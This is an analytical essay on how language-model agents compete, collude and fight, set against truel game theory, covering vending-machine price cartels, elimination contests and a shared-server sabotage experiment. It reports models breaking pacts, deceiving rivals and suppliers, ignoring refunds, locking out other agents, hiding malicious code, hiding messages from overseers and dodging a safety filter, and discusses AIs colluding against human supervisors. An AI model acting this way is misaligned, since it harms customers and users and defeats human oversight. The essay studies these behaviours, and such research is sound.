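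GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the first price pact. Drinks cost the operators $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus lost all its water sales overnight and matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, even though Sol had broken the pact first.

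A simple calculation shows why such a pact is weak. Suppose customers always buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal. At $2.15, each operator earns 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents for every bottle sold by the three. If Sol undercuts the others by a cent, it earns 64 cents on every bottle. If its rivals match the price a day later, Sol is back to a third of the sales and earns a third of a cent less per bottle sold by the three than it did under the pact. That loss would take about four months to cancel out the one day's gain. If the rivals instead cut their prices to cost and held them there, Sol would lose the gain in two days. The pact failed partly because Opus responded so mildly to the breach.

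TechRepublic and Inc. Russia report Andon Labs' count of broken agreements. The arena balances in this table come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, and the single-player scores come from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

| Model | Single-player average | Agreements broken | Arena balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 2 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 11 | about $7,000 |
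| Kimi K3 | not in the top ten | 1 | about $3,200 |

TechRepublic presents the $11,182 as Opus 5's result against competitors, but on the leaderboard it is the model's single-player score.

Opus, the best single-player model, broke the most agreements in the arena but came second. The gap between Opus and Sol over six games is too small to show that the pressure of two rivals held Opus back. The effect of two rivals is clearer in Kimi's result. In a truel, the weakest player benefits while the other two fight, but in a market, two strong sellers that undercut each other also take the third seller's customers. TechFeed reports that Opus dropped an agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, during which both rivals undercut Kimi's prices.

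Opus 5 also tried to make its rivals depend on it. Without being asked, it started a wholesale business and offered the other vending-machine operators discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it. It threatened a price war if they refused. This is a way of buying off opponents that the supplier can enforce by withdrawing the discount.

### Why the models made and broke pacts

Part of this behaviour comes from Andon Labs' instructions, which tell each model that only its final bank balance counts. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests, since there was no clear penalty. It paid customers $8.54 over the six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won.

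Training seems to matter as well. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that Anthropic traced similar behaviour in Claude to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors.

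Competing for profit doesn't always lead models to form cartels. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. But its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). None of the three models in that contest colluded, though all three deceived their suppliers and Opus 5.5 also refused refunds.

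It is uncertain how well these results apply to real businesses. The models knew they were in a simulation, and Inc. Russia reports that the researchers think the test yielded individual observations and was too limited for a firm ranking of the models' reliability.

### Would misaligned AIs ally against humans?

In the vending games, rivals still made pacts at their customers' expense. Some AI safety researchers worry about the same problem on a much larger scale, among very capable AIs whose goals conflict with human goals and with one another's. One proposal is to have these AIs supervise each other and to reward any AI that exposes another's misconduct. They would have no loyalty to each other, so each should be willing to inform on the rest.

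Critics reply that powerful enemies often cooperate against a weaker party that has something they want, as rival colonial powers did. The powerful can talk to one another more often and more precisely than the weak can talk to either of them. If humans offer one AI a reward for exposing its rival, the two AIs may negotiate a thousand times before the humans return for an answer. The first AI can use the humans' offer to extract a concession, and its rival can offer more than the humans did. The humans never hear the counter-offer, so they cannot respond to it.

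If the AIs were much more intelligent than people, they might not need to talk to reach a bargain. There may be only a few good ways to reason, and if so, very capable AIs would come to reason alike. Each could then predict that the others would join a conspiracy if it did, just as two old friends might give the police the same false alibi without agreeing on it first. Humans reason differently, so they and the AIs could not predict each other, and humans would be left out of the bargain.

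The AIs could also solve the problem of broken promises by together building a new AI that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, and giving it all their resources. They would need a way to verify the new AI's goals. Humans could not join if they couldn't specify their goals precisely or check the new AI's design. If humans banned communication between the AIs, the AIs might hide messages in ordinary text or code.

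This argument is weakest on what happens after the humans lose control. The AIs then no longer share an enemy, and the thresholds above apply to their pact. If the stronger of two AIs never misses, it will break the pact unless peace is worth as much to it as sole victory. The weaker AI can foresee this and may prefer to keep the humans in control, just as C may want to keep A. A jointly built successor would remove the danger, but each AI could try to sabotage it during construction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AIs could make binding agreements before they moved against humans.

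Supporters of mutual supervision can also point out that a conspiracy fails if even one member reports it. If each of ten AIs stays silent with probability 0.95, and they decide independently, all ten stay silent only 60% of the time, and with fifty AIs this falls to 8%. But copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently. Anderson argues that misbehaviour can spread through many copies at once, and recommends monitoring a model with a different one, ideally from another family.

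Experiments give some support to the idea that AIs cooperate when they expect to reason alike. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. A model cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of itself if the stranger's choices seemed correlated with its own. But model families differed widely, and some models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. Current models from different companies do not appear to have converged on one way of reasoning, although the critics' claim is about far more capable systems.

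Another advantage humans have is that they choose which AIs to run and how those AIs can communicate. Recent incidents show how hard this control is to maintain. During a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, agents from OpenAI used file names in a software package system as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing that it was one, and the agents later set it up again. Anderson found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated through public code repositories during tests.

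These cases are a poor test of mutual supervision because the agents were not rivals with opposed goals. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, which would help explain why none of them informed on the others. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off its monitoring for those tests.

The vending games come closer to the proposal, since their rivals did report each other. But such reports can mislead. Sol accused Opus of undercutting a price that Sol had undercut first, so a manager who trusted the report would have punished the wrong model. An overseer who relies on rivals to expose one another needs an independent record of what each did.

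## Elimination contests between language models

In an elimination contest, as in a truel, the loser is eliminated and the survivors can then attack one another, whereas a vending-machine operator that loses a price war can still compete the next day. Several elimination contests between language models give evidence on whether models attack the strongest rival, whether weak ones refrain from attacking, and whether the most capable model survives.

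### A ten-player truel

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the oldest tests and the one closest to the theory. Its benchmark, GAMA-Bench, has eight games, including Battle Royale, a truel extended to ten players. The players' hit rates ran from 35% to 80% in steps of five percentage points, and the least accurate player shot first. The prompt gave everyone's hit rate and the option to miss on purpose. All ten players were copies of one model, so they differed only in their assigned hit rates.

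OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rarely aimed at the most accurate opponent and did not miss on purpose. In round 19 of one game, only players 7, 8 and 10 remained, with hit rates of 65%, 70% and 80%. It was player 7's turn, which put it in C's position in the order C, B, A.

The duel formula gives player 7 a 73% chance of beating player 8 if it shoots first and a 22% chance if it shoots second. Against player 10, its chances are 70% and 14%.

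Suppose player 7 misses on purpose. Player 8 then hits player 10 with probability 0.7. If player 8 misses, player 10 hits player 8 with probability 0.8. If both miss, player 7 is back where it started. Its chance of winning is therefore

(0.7 × 0.726 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.699)/(1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.719.

If it first takes one shot at player 10, its chance is

0.65 × 0.218 + 0.35 × 0.719 = 0.393.

A shot at player 8 is even worse, at 0.343. GPT-3.5 shot at player 10, and player 8 then fired at player 7. A hit cuts player 7's chance of winning to 22%, while a miss leaves it at 72%.

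Huang and colleagues scored each model by how often it aimed at the most accurate opponent. The latest version of GPT-3.5 averaged 28.6 out of 100 over five games. A player choosing targets at random would score about 31 if every stage of the game lasted equally long, so GPT-3.5's choices showed no sign of depending on its opponents' accuracy. Two larger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, scored much higher, at 86.8 and 92.7.

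Those scores show that the larger models usually targeted the strongest opponent, but not that they played well. A deliberate miss earned no credit, even when it was the best move, so Player 7 got full marks for its mistake and would have scored nothing for passing. Also, with more than three players, the strongest opponent is not always the best target.

### Knowing the answer and acting on it

Early models could fail even when asked directly for the solution. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) tested three models on the truel puzzle. Llama 2, playing the weakest gunman, chose to shoot at the one who never misses. Its reasoning was that fewer people would then be shooting at it, and that the remaining opponent would spend the next turn shooting at the man Llama 2 had just eliminated. GPT-4 gave the best answer of the three.

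More recent models give the correct solution. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Open Debate*, an online panel, five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro) answered the version with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. All five advised the weakest player to fire into the air and gave its chance of winning as about 39.7%.

GPT-5.4 made one error when it gave the chance of winning after shooting at the strongest player as 71/189 instead of 59/189, which is the result of using 1/3 instead of 1/7 as the chance of winning the duel that follows a hit. Passing was still better by its figures. The models had seen one another's arguments before giving the published answers, so the five solutions are not independent, although each model said it was keeping its original position.

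The puzzle is also famous, and these are its usual numbers, so a model could be recalling the answer. Grok 4.1 Fast gave a general rule that the weakest player should miss on purpose while all three are alive. The rule is right for these numbers but wrong for accuracies of 1, 0.3 and 0.2, where the weakest player should shoot. Asking about that case would better test whether a model can work out when to miss.

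Solving the truel puzzle does not show that a model would hold back during a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of ordinary tasks, in which the model should act in one version and refrain in the other. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and refrained correctly 59.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had solved the truel puzzle, scored 90.5% on acting and 65.4% on refraining. Only Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on refraining (79.0%) than on acting (76.5%). None of these tasks involved rivals, and the reasons for refraining were different from C's. Still, an agent that tends to act when it should stop seems unlikely to give up a turn in a fight.

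Models readily pass when they lose nothing by doing so. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models had to vote out one of their group, with $1 million for charity as the prize. Before the vote, they could openly name a target or stay silent, and all six stayed silent. They gave up no chance to eliminate a rival, because the vote was still to come, and naming a target early would only have invited retaliation.

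### When votes replace shots

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports a much larger contest, with 999 games among 49 models. The games resemble the television show *Survivor*. Seven models start each game under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, the remaining players talk privately in pairs, argue publicly for staying, and vote secretly to remove someone. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two.

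Every model has one vote, so a more capable model can gain an advantage only by persuading the others. It also eventually needs the support of players it helped eliminate, whereas eliminated players in a truel are no longer a threat.

Murphy gives each model a skill rating and estimates its chance of winning as its rating divided by the sum of all seven players' ratings. GPT-5.5 was far ahead with 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86. Against six opponents rated 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64, or 48% of the time. It actually won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%. If all seven players were equal, each would win 14% of the time.

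The formula has the same form as the one for a random-order truel in which players pick their targets at random. If players singled out the most capable model, its chance of winning would no longer be proportional to its skill. Murphy does not report whom the players voted out early, so it is unclear whether the leading models attracted more votes. If they did, the extra votes did not make GPT-5.5 an underdog. Murphy has published the game logs, which record every vote, so other researchers could check.

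A strong model might escape attention in this game because the others do not know its name or record and can judge it only by what it says. A persuasive model can also direct votes towards someone else, a defence that players in a truel lack.

The players in Murphy's sample game usually gave reasons other than strength for their votes. In the first round, two players agreed not to vote for each other and to remove whoever made the weakest case for staying, rather than the strongest opponent. With five players left, one accused two others of coordinating because they had used nearly the same phrases. Those two and a third player then voted the accuser out, complaining that it cared more about alliances than about how players had behaved. In the last elimination, one member of the first-round pact voted against its partner and reached the final, where it lost.

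Models sometimes do target strong players near the end of a game, when they can foresee whom they will face. In lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark*, an earlier contest with eight players and a similar jury, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to break with its closest ally, which it considered "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". DeepSeek R1 wanted to remove a player whom the jury would like better than itself. Players in a truel choose targets in the same way. But lechmazur chose these remarks because they were entertaining, so they do not show how often models think this way.

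Being weak does not seem to offer much protection in games that depend on alliances. *SLS-Bench v1* uses So Long Sucker, a four-player game in which players need allies but only one can win. In games that included a human player, Llama 3.3 70B won 2.8% of the time and was eliminated first 37.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if all players were equal. Unlike in a truel, a weak player in a game of alliances may be easy to remove and of little use as a partner.

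### Favouring models from the same developer

Voting in Agent Island also showed a bias unrelated to strength. When the two finalists came from different companies, Murphy found that a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from its own developer, after adjusting for how popular each company's models were.

The bias was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google (10.4), xAI (7.5) and Anthropic (3.7) were too uncertain to rule out chance. Since the players were anonymous, the voters may have responded to a familiar style of argument.

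An OpenAI model does better when other OpenAI models are on the jury. Murphy points out that this undermines the skill ratings, which assume that a model's skill does not depend on who else is playing. But this bias cannot explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better than the other OpenAI models, because they could benefit from it too.

A company label can affect votes even when it is false. In one exchange in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), twelve agents were choosing whom to remove, and a removal needed at least eight votes. The experimenters had told a GPT model in its prompt that it was a Gemma, one of Google's open models. Acting on that label, it proposed removing an agent from the GPT group, its own family, to cut the group from three members to two. This is a single example, but on a server where agents can see which company made each of them,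 such labels might matter more than capability in deciding who attacks whom.

### A battle royale with guns and cars

*A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes a contest much closer to a physical fight. Liang works for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers. Eleven models played 30 games on the same two-dimensional map, which had weapons, armour and cars. A safe zone shrank until the survivors had to meet, and any model that stayed outside it eventually died. Each model could keep notes from one game to the next.

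Liang reports each model's wins, kills and zone deaths. Subtracting a model's wins and zone deaths from its 30 games gives the number of times a rival killed it.

| Model | Wins | Kills | Deaths to rivals | Deaths to the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13 | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 26 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT 5.4 | 2 | 38 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 16 | 27 | 3 |

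Rivals killed Grok, the most successful model, only twice in 30 games. This appears to be the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the figures count only deaths, and Grok may have survived many attacks. It also often rammed opponents with cars, which no other model did regularly.

The rules made it hard to target the strongest player anyway, because the models knew one another only by letter. Each model kept its letter, so the others could perhaps have learned from their notes that player L was dangerous, but Liang describes no attempt to combine against it. The contest therefore mainly tests how aggressively and carefully the models fought, and provides little evidence about how they choose between a strong and a weak rival.

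Grok was aggressive but selective. It wrote in its notes that it should fire only when its chance of hitting was above 90%. Its restraint differed from C's in the truel because Grok was only waiting for a better shot.

DeepSeek V4 Flash came closer to C's approach but did badly. It stayed inside the safe zone, took easy kills and avoided the fight for the final circle. Rivals killed it 27 times, the most of any model. Unlike C, it could not count on its opponents to aim elsewhere. Starting location may also have mattered. Models that started at the most popular place won 4% of the time, while those that started at the warehouse, which few chose, won 5 of 23 attempts (22%). These figures do not separate the effect of the place from the skill of the models that chose it.

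GPT 5.4 killed 38 opponents but won only twice, fewer than the 2.7 wins expected if all players were equal. It may have worn itself out to the benefit of others, but Liang's scoring also rewarded kills, giving five points for each and ten for finishing first. GPT 5.4 averaged 12.2 points a game, close behind Grok's 13.1, so seeking fights was a reasonable way to collect points, even if it was a poor way to be the last one alive.

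Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed truces more often than any other model. In one game it proposed teaming up four times in the first 50 turns and told everyone where a sniper was, but nobody answered. In another it began unarmed, requested spare equipment, came under attack from several players and still won. Liang thinks Sonnet lost some games because it was trained to be helpful and cautious, and calls this an "alignment tax". That might explain the seven games in which Sonnet killed nobody, but not why it won more often than any model except Grok. Liang did not test the idea by changing a model's training.

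The wording of the prompt may matter as much as the model's character. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy and could attack each other or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked under either wording. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials per condition, and all these models are now old. Even so, a model's behaviour in a video game is a weak guide to what it would do on a company's server if it knows the game is a game.

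Thirty games on one map are also too few to rank the models precisely. Grok's 13 wins are far more than one of eleven equal players would be expected to get by luck, but its true win rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. The difference between Sonnet's five wins and GPT 5.4's two could easily be chance. Liang left out the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to save money.

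### Different contests, different winners

Capability clearly affects who survives, but contests call for different skills, and a model that is good at one can be poor at another. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of 30 games in Liang's battle royale, where models had to time shots and drive a car, but only 1 of 34 in Agent Island, where they had to win over a jury. GPT-5.4 won only 2 of 30 games in the battle royale but 68 of 254 in Agent Island, nearly twice as many as it would have won if every player had an equal chance.

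A model's strength can also depend on its settings. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without step-by-step reasoning in a four-player conquest game that involves negotiation. With reasoning, it was about as strong as the average human player, as were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without reasoning, it was weaker than the humans. Two agents with the same model name could therefore pose very different threats, and a rival that knew only the name would misjudge one of them.

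*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten mostly small or older models across 22 games. In the two games about alliances and elimination, the ranking was similar to the overall one, and weaker models had no general advantage. But the ranking in these two games was the least reliable in the study, because results from random halves of the games correlated only moderately (0.55).

The weakest model overall, Qwen3-1.7B, came first in three other games. One of them rewards whoever picks the less popular option. In another, Sheriff of Nottingham, players smuggle goods past a sheriff, who can inspect their bags or take a bribe. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took the bribe, which earned them slightly more gold than an inspection would have. But the smuggler gained about five gold on them each time, and the player with the most gold wins. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with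 a bribe. The stronger models made the same kind of mistake as player 7 in GAMA-Bench, by taking an immediate gain that helped a rival more.

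## Three agents with conflicting orders on one server

Removing rivals was part of the game in the elimination contests, but the agents in Anthropic's shared-server experiment had only a programming job. Nobody told them to compete, and at first they did not know they were sharing the server.

Each run used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine, which they shared, held a Python backend. One agent had orders to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. All three had full administrator rights on the shared machine but no built-in way to communicate. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and completed 120 runs per model.

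### From discovery to suspicion

Every model soon noticed the interference and assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The three orders did conflict, but each agent was only following its own instructions.

Players in a truel cannot make this mistake, because they know all their opponents and what each one wants. The agents on the server had to work out who else was there and what the others wanted. An agent has reason to defend its work against a malicious rival, but if the rival has contradictory instructions, the agent can stop and ask the people who gave them. Agents that wrongly assumed malice overlooked this option. Players in a truel don't have it, because nobody outside the game can change its rules.

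Anthropic compares the agents' orders to a request to buy new shoes, which leaves the size and budget unstated. An order to migrate a program presumably also has unstated conditions, such as not attacking colleagues working on the same machine.

### Sabotage and the choice of target

The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that kept finding and stopping the others' programs. They also wrote code that copied itself, and disguised some of their malicious code as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's guard script would leave it alone. The agent's stated purpose was camouflage, though such a disguise could also set two rivals against each other, as a forged log entry would.

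The main strategy for a truel, attacking the stronger opponent, was no use here because the three agents were equally capable. It is still best to be the agent that nobody attacks, but these agents were copies of the same model, so nothing about the model gave them a reason to leave one in particular alone.

An agent might have been able to attack both rivals at once. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking both rivals' administrator rights, which would change the incentive to strike first. Suppose three players who never miss take turns in a fixed order. In a truel, a player who shoots one rival is then shot by the other, so no one shoots if every player places any value on peace. If one attack can remove both rivals, the first to strike wins, and a player will hold fire only if it values peace at least as much as victory.

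The same agent described the lockout as "very aggressive" and potentially harmful to real colleagues. It weighed this against an "infinite deploy war" that would make the live system unusable. A shooter that misses in a truel loses only its turn, but a long fight on the server damaged the system that the agents were fighting over. That damage is as good a reason to stop fighting as it is to end the fight quickly by force.

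### How the runs ended

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. The last column of the table follows from the fact that only one version of the program could run.

| Outcome | What had to happen | Whose orders could be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent revoked the others' access | The winner's |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part | The remaining agent's |
| Truce | All three agreed to a way of ending the conflict | Nobody's until a human decided, or those of the agent the others gave way to |
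| Not settled | The conflict outlasted the four hours | Nobody's |

In a truel, C, the weakest shooter, holds fire in order to win later. A passive agent on the server behaved similarly, but it had given up, so the remaining agent could finish its migration unopposed.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, ended by force or did not settle, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it came out in June 2026, reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). The gap between Mythos 5 and the oldest models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

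The truel also predicts that more capable agents will finish sooner. If all three players have accuracy p, each hit takes 1/p turns on average. A fight to the end needs two hits, so it lasts an average of 20 turns at an accuracy of 0.1 and 2.5 turns at 0.8. The newer models did settle sooner, but Mythos 5 nearly always did so by agreement, an ending the standard truel does not include.

Anthropic says the older models failed because they were repeatedly unable to consider the other agents' goals. These models kept escalating, citing their own instructions, and behaved worst of all the models tested. In a truel, predicting how the others will respond helps a player choose whom to shoot and when to pass. On the server, an agent that made similar predictions could realize that the others would keep fighting as long as it did, and that they might have reasons like its own.

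However, more capable models did not always make peace more often. A reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, reports that Sonnet 5 had the second-highest share of truces, although Sonnet models are smaller than Anthropic's Opus and Mythos models. It also cites the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as evidence that a more intelligent model is not always better at ending a conflict. In another Anthropic experiment, in which teams of agents built a game, Sonnet 5 was the only model that worked extensively on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Its training may have improved its ability to work with others separately from its general capability.

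### Lockouts that turned into truces

The 98% figure describes only how runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent settled the conflict by force before the lockout was undone and the agents agreed to a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models often locked out the others before resolving the conflict productively. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and can resort to force more quickly.

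No player in a truel would give up a victory like this, because every player values sole survival at least as much as peace, even one that wants only to survive. Fear of immediate retaliation is also a poor explanation, since the other agents had lost the access they needed to strike back. The winning agent must have cared about something besides completing its own migration, or realized only afterwards that its user would not want to win this way.

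What the agents wrote supports this reading. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, they left apologies in files or in the notes attached to their code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had shown integrity and said of its own conduct, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

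An agent that apologizes afterwards may have known at the time that it was doing wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In some of these cases, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping while it acted. The cases come from other tests and from early use, so they do not prove that the agents on the server had the same awareness, but they suggest that teaching a model which actions are wrong may not be enough to prevent a lockout.

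Another possible explanation is that the agents made peace because they suspected a test and thought someone was watching. The system card reports that Mythos 5 is somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider whether it is in a test. When Anthropic altered its internal activity to reduce that suspicion, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. This result makes the explanation less likely, but Anthropic did not design the check for conflicts between agents.

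### A contest that favoured one side

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict with a contest. They compared the program's performance in each language, and the agents with the slower versions gave way. In one of these runs, the Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing them for its own benefit. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the code, abandoning their users' instructions.

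The three agents had equal skill, so the Rust agent's advantage came from its assignment and from the rule it proposed. Rust programs usually run fast, so a speed test favoured that agent. If the agents had compared how easily the company's staff could maintain each program, another language might have won. The first agent to suggest how to settle a dispute can suggest a method that favours itself, and accuracy does not measure this advantage.

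Why would the other two accept? Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rust has an 80% chance of winning the contest and the other languages have 10% each. If the agents fought instead, each would win a third of the time. An agent that cared only about its own migration would refuse the contest. But suppose it gives a peaceful defeat some value v, where its own success is worth 1 and losing a fight is worth nothing. It should then accept the contest if

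0.1 + 0.9 × v ≥ 1/3,

which means that v must be at least 0.26. Once it has lost, it could still go back on the agreement and restart the fight, with a one-in-three chance of winning. To keep its word, it needs a v of at least 1/3. A moderate preference for an orderly result would therefore be enough to explain both decisions, even without a penalty for cheating.

The vending-machine operators' price pacts had no such support, because each operator was trying only to increase its own bank balance. The agents on the server had no score to maximize, and they were all copies of one model. A group of different models might not have accepted the contest or its result so readily.

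### Who gains from the truce?

The essay *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the contest was a success for the agents but a failure for two of the three users. The agents agreed among themselves which version to keep, though that decision belonged to their users. The essay warns that as agents get better at reaching agreements, they may also get better at replacing their users' goals with their own.

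The number of disappointed users is weaker evidence than it seems. Only one version could run, so at least two users had to go without their migration, whatever the agents did. A contest, like a lockout, gives one user what they asked for and the other two nothing. It does less damage than a fight and is more likely to leave a fast program in place. All three users lost the chance to decide. Even the Rust user might have preferred Go after learning that a colleague had a good reason for wanting it.

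A truce in which the agents stop and ask for help avoids this problem. It leaves every migration unfinished, but someone with authority can then choose a migration, change the orders or cancel the project. The 98% figure for Mythos 5 covers both kinds of truce, so it does not show how often the users got to decide.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends rules that agents cannot renegotiate. Agents should not have administrator rights, and someone other than the agents should judge whether a job is done. When their instructions conflict, the system should halt them and return the decision to humans. A coordinator with real control could also have picked one language before work began. These measures would have prevented most of the conflict in this experiment, but they would be harder to apply where agents belong to different companies and no one has authority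 over them all.

It is also difficult to train agents to give way at the right times. Anderson sees the experiment as a case of overeager agents, and expects that as training becomes more aggressive, subtler mistakes in their instructions could lead to conflict. Training agents to resist exploitation might make this worse by tying them more closely to their current goals. The losing agents' concession was useful on this server, but agents that readily abandon their own task for one chosen by a group are easier to draw into collusion, which could be dangerous if the group has decided to do something harmful.

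### Equal agents and a built-in conflict

The experiment's main limitation for the theory of unequal standoffs is that every run used three copies of one model, so a strong agent never shared a server with a weak one. The results therefore do not show whether the others would combine against the strongest agent, or whether the weakest would gain by staying out of the fight. Mythos 5's truces with copies of itself do not show that it would make peace with Sonnet 4.6, which it might be able to lock out with little risk.

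Copies of one model also tend to act alike, so when one is ready to stop, the others may be too. This could make truces easier to reach than in a mixed group. To separate the effect of capability from the advantage of being assigned Rust, researchers could put Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 on one server and rotate the three languages among them.

Anthropic tested only its own models and published the results in a blog post, without a formal paper or code. There is little other testing to compare these results with. Anderson notes that AI companies' system cards contain hardly any evaluations of several agents interacting.

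The results also don't show how often agents fight in ordinary use, because the researchers created the conflict and gave every agent the means to attack. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but does not describe the case. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that agents in normal use rarely have both contradictory tasks and administrator rights.

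Agents can also fight even when their tasks don't conflict. Anthropic's system card describes a case that the company's monitoring found in internal use of Mythos 5. Many agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault sometimes started them in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests. The agents stopped one another's processes and tried to protect their own with disguised names and decoys. Some mistakenly concluded that a safety filter was reacting to words in their reasoning, so they disguised their vocabulary.

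Anthropic calls such fights very rare. It found only this one, and groups them with behaviours that appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model responses it monitored. But those responses include all the ones from agents that had no other agent to fight with. Estimating the risk on a shared server would require knowing how often agents shared a workspace by accident and how many of those cases turned into fights.

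## What a fixed order and a hit-or-miss result leave out

The agents that fought over a working directory in Anthropic's mathematics runs did not take turns, and a process that one of them stopped could start again. In the standard truel, players take turns and cannot return once eliminated. The truel also reduces each player's skill to one number, has every player choose independently, and lets nobody join or intervene. Deployed agents can violate all of these assumptions, which affects some of the truel's conclusions more than others.

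### Agents that do not wait their turn

In a truel, play waits while each player thinks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, measured how language models perform when the game doesn't wait for them. In one level of their shooting game, four agents each try to be the last survivor while a toxic zone closes in. The turn-based version waits until every agent has chosen an action. The real-time versions advance every 250 or 40 milliseconds, and an agent that hasn't yet chosen stands still. Scores run from 0 to 1, with kills counting for three quarters of the score and survival time for one quarter.

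| Model | Typical time per decision | Turn-based score | Score at 250 ms | Score at 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9 s | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Gemini stayed in front, but its lead over Gemma shrank from 0.75 to 0.43. Across all the game's levels, Gemini hit with 82% of its shots in turn-based play but only 23% at 40 milliseconds, largely because its targets had moved by the time it fired. Accuracy is fixed in the truel, but in this game it depended on the pace of play. The small models scored slightly more in real time, probably because their opponents played worse.

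In a second tournament, the ranking depended on whether the game waited for each agent to decide. A bot that follows simple rules and decides almost instantly scored 0.25 in turn-based play, well behind Qwen 3.5 27B (0.45) and Gemma 4 31B (0.43). At 40 milliseconds, the bot scored 0.31 and both models scored 0.25. A turn-based test can therefore give the wrong answer about which agent is strongest, and so about which one to attack first.

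To test whether slowness was the cause, Wang and colleagues added artificial delays to Qwen 3.5 27B in games against the bot. With three extra seconds per decision, its score fell from 0.38 to 0.16. More reasoning can also hurt performance by slowing decisions. Giving Gemini a memory and several rounds of thought before each action raised its decision time to 5.9 seconds. In a cooperative level, this helped when the game waited for Gemini to act but hurt at the 40-millisecond setting. The truel leaves out this effect because it assumes that working out the best target takes no time.

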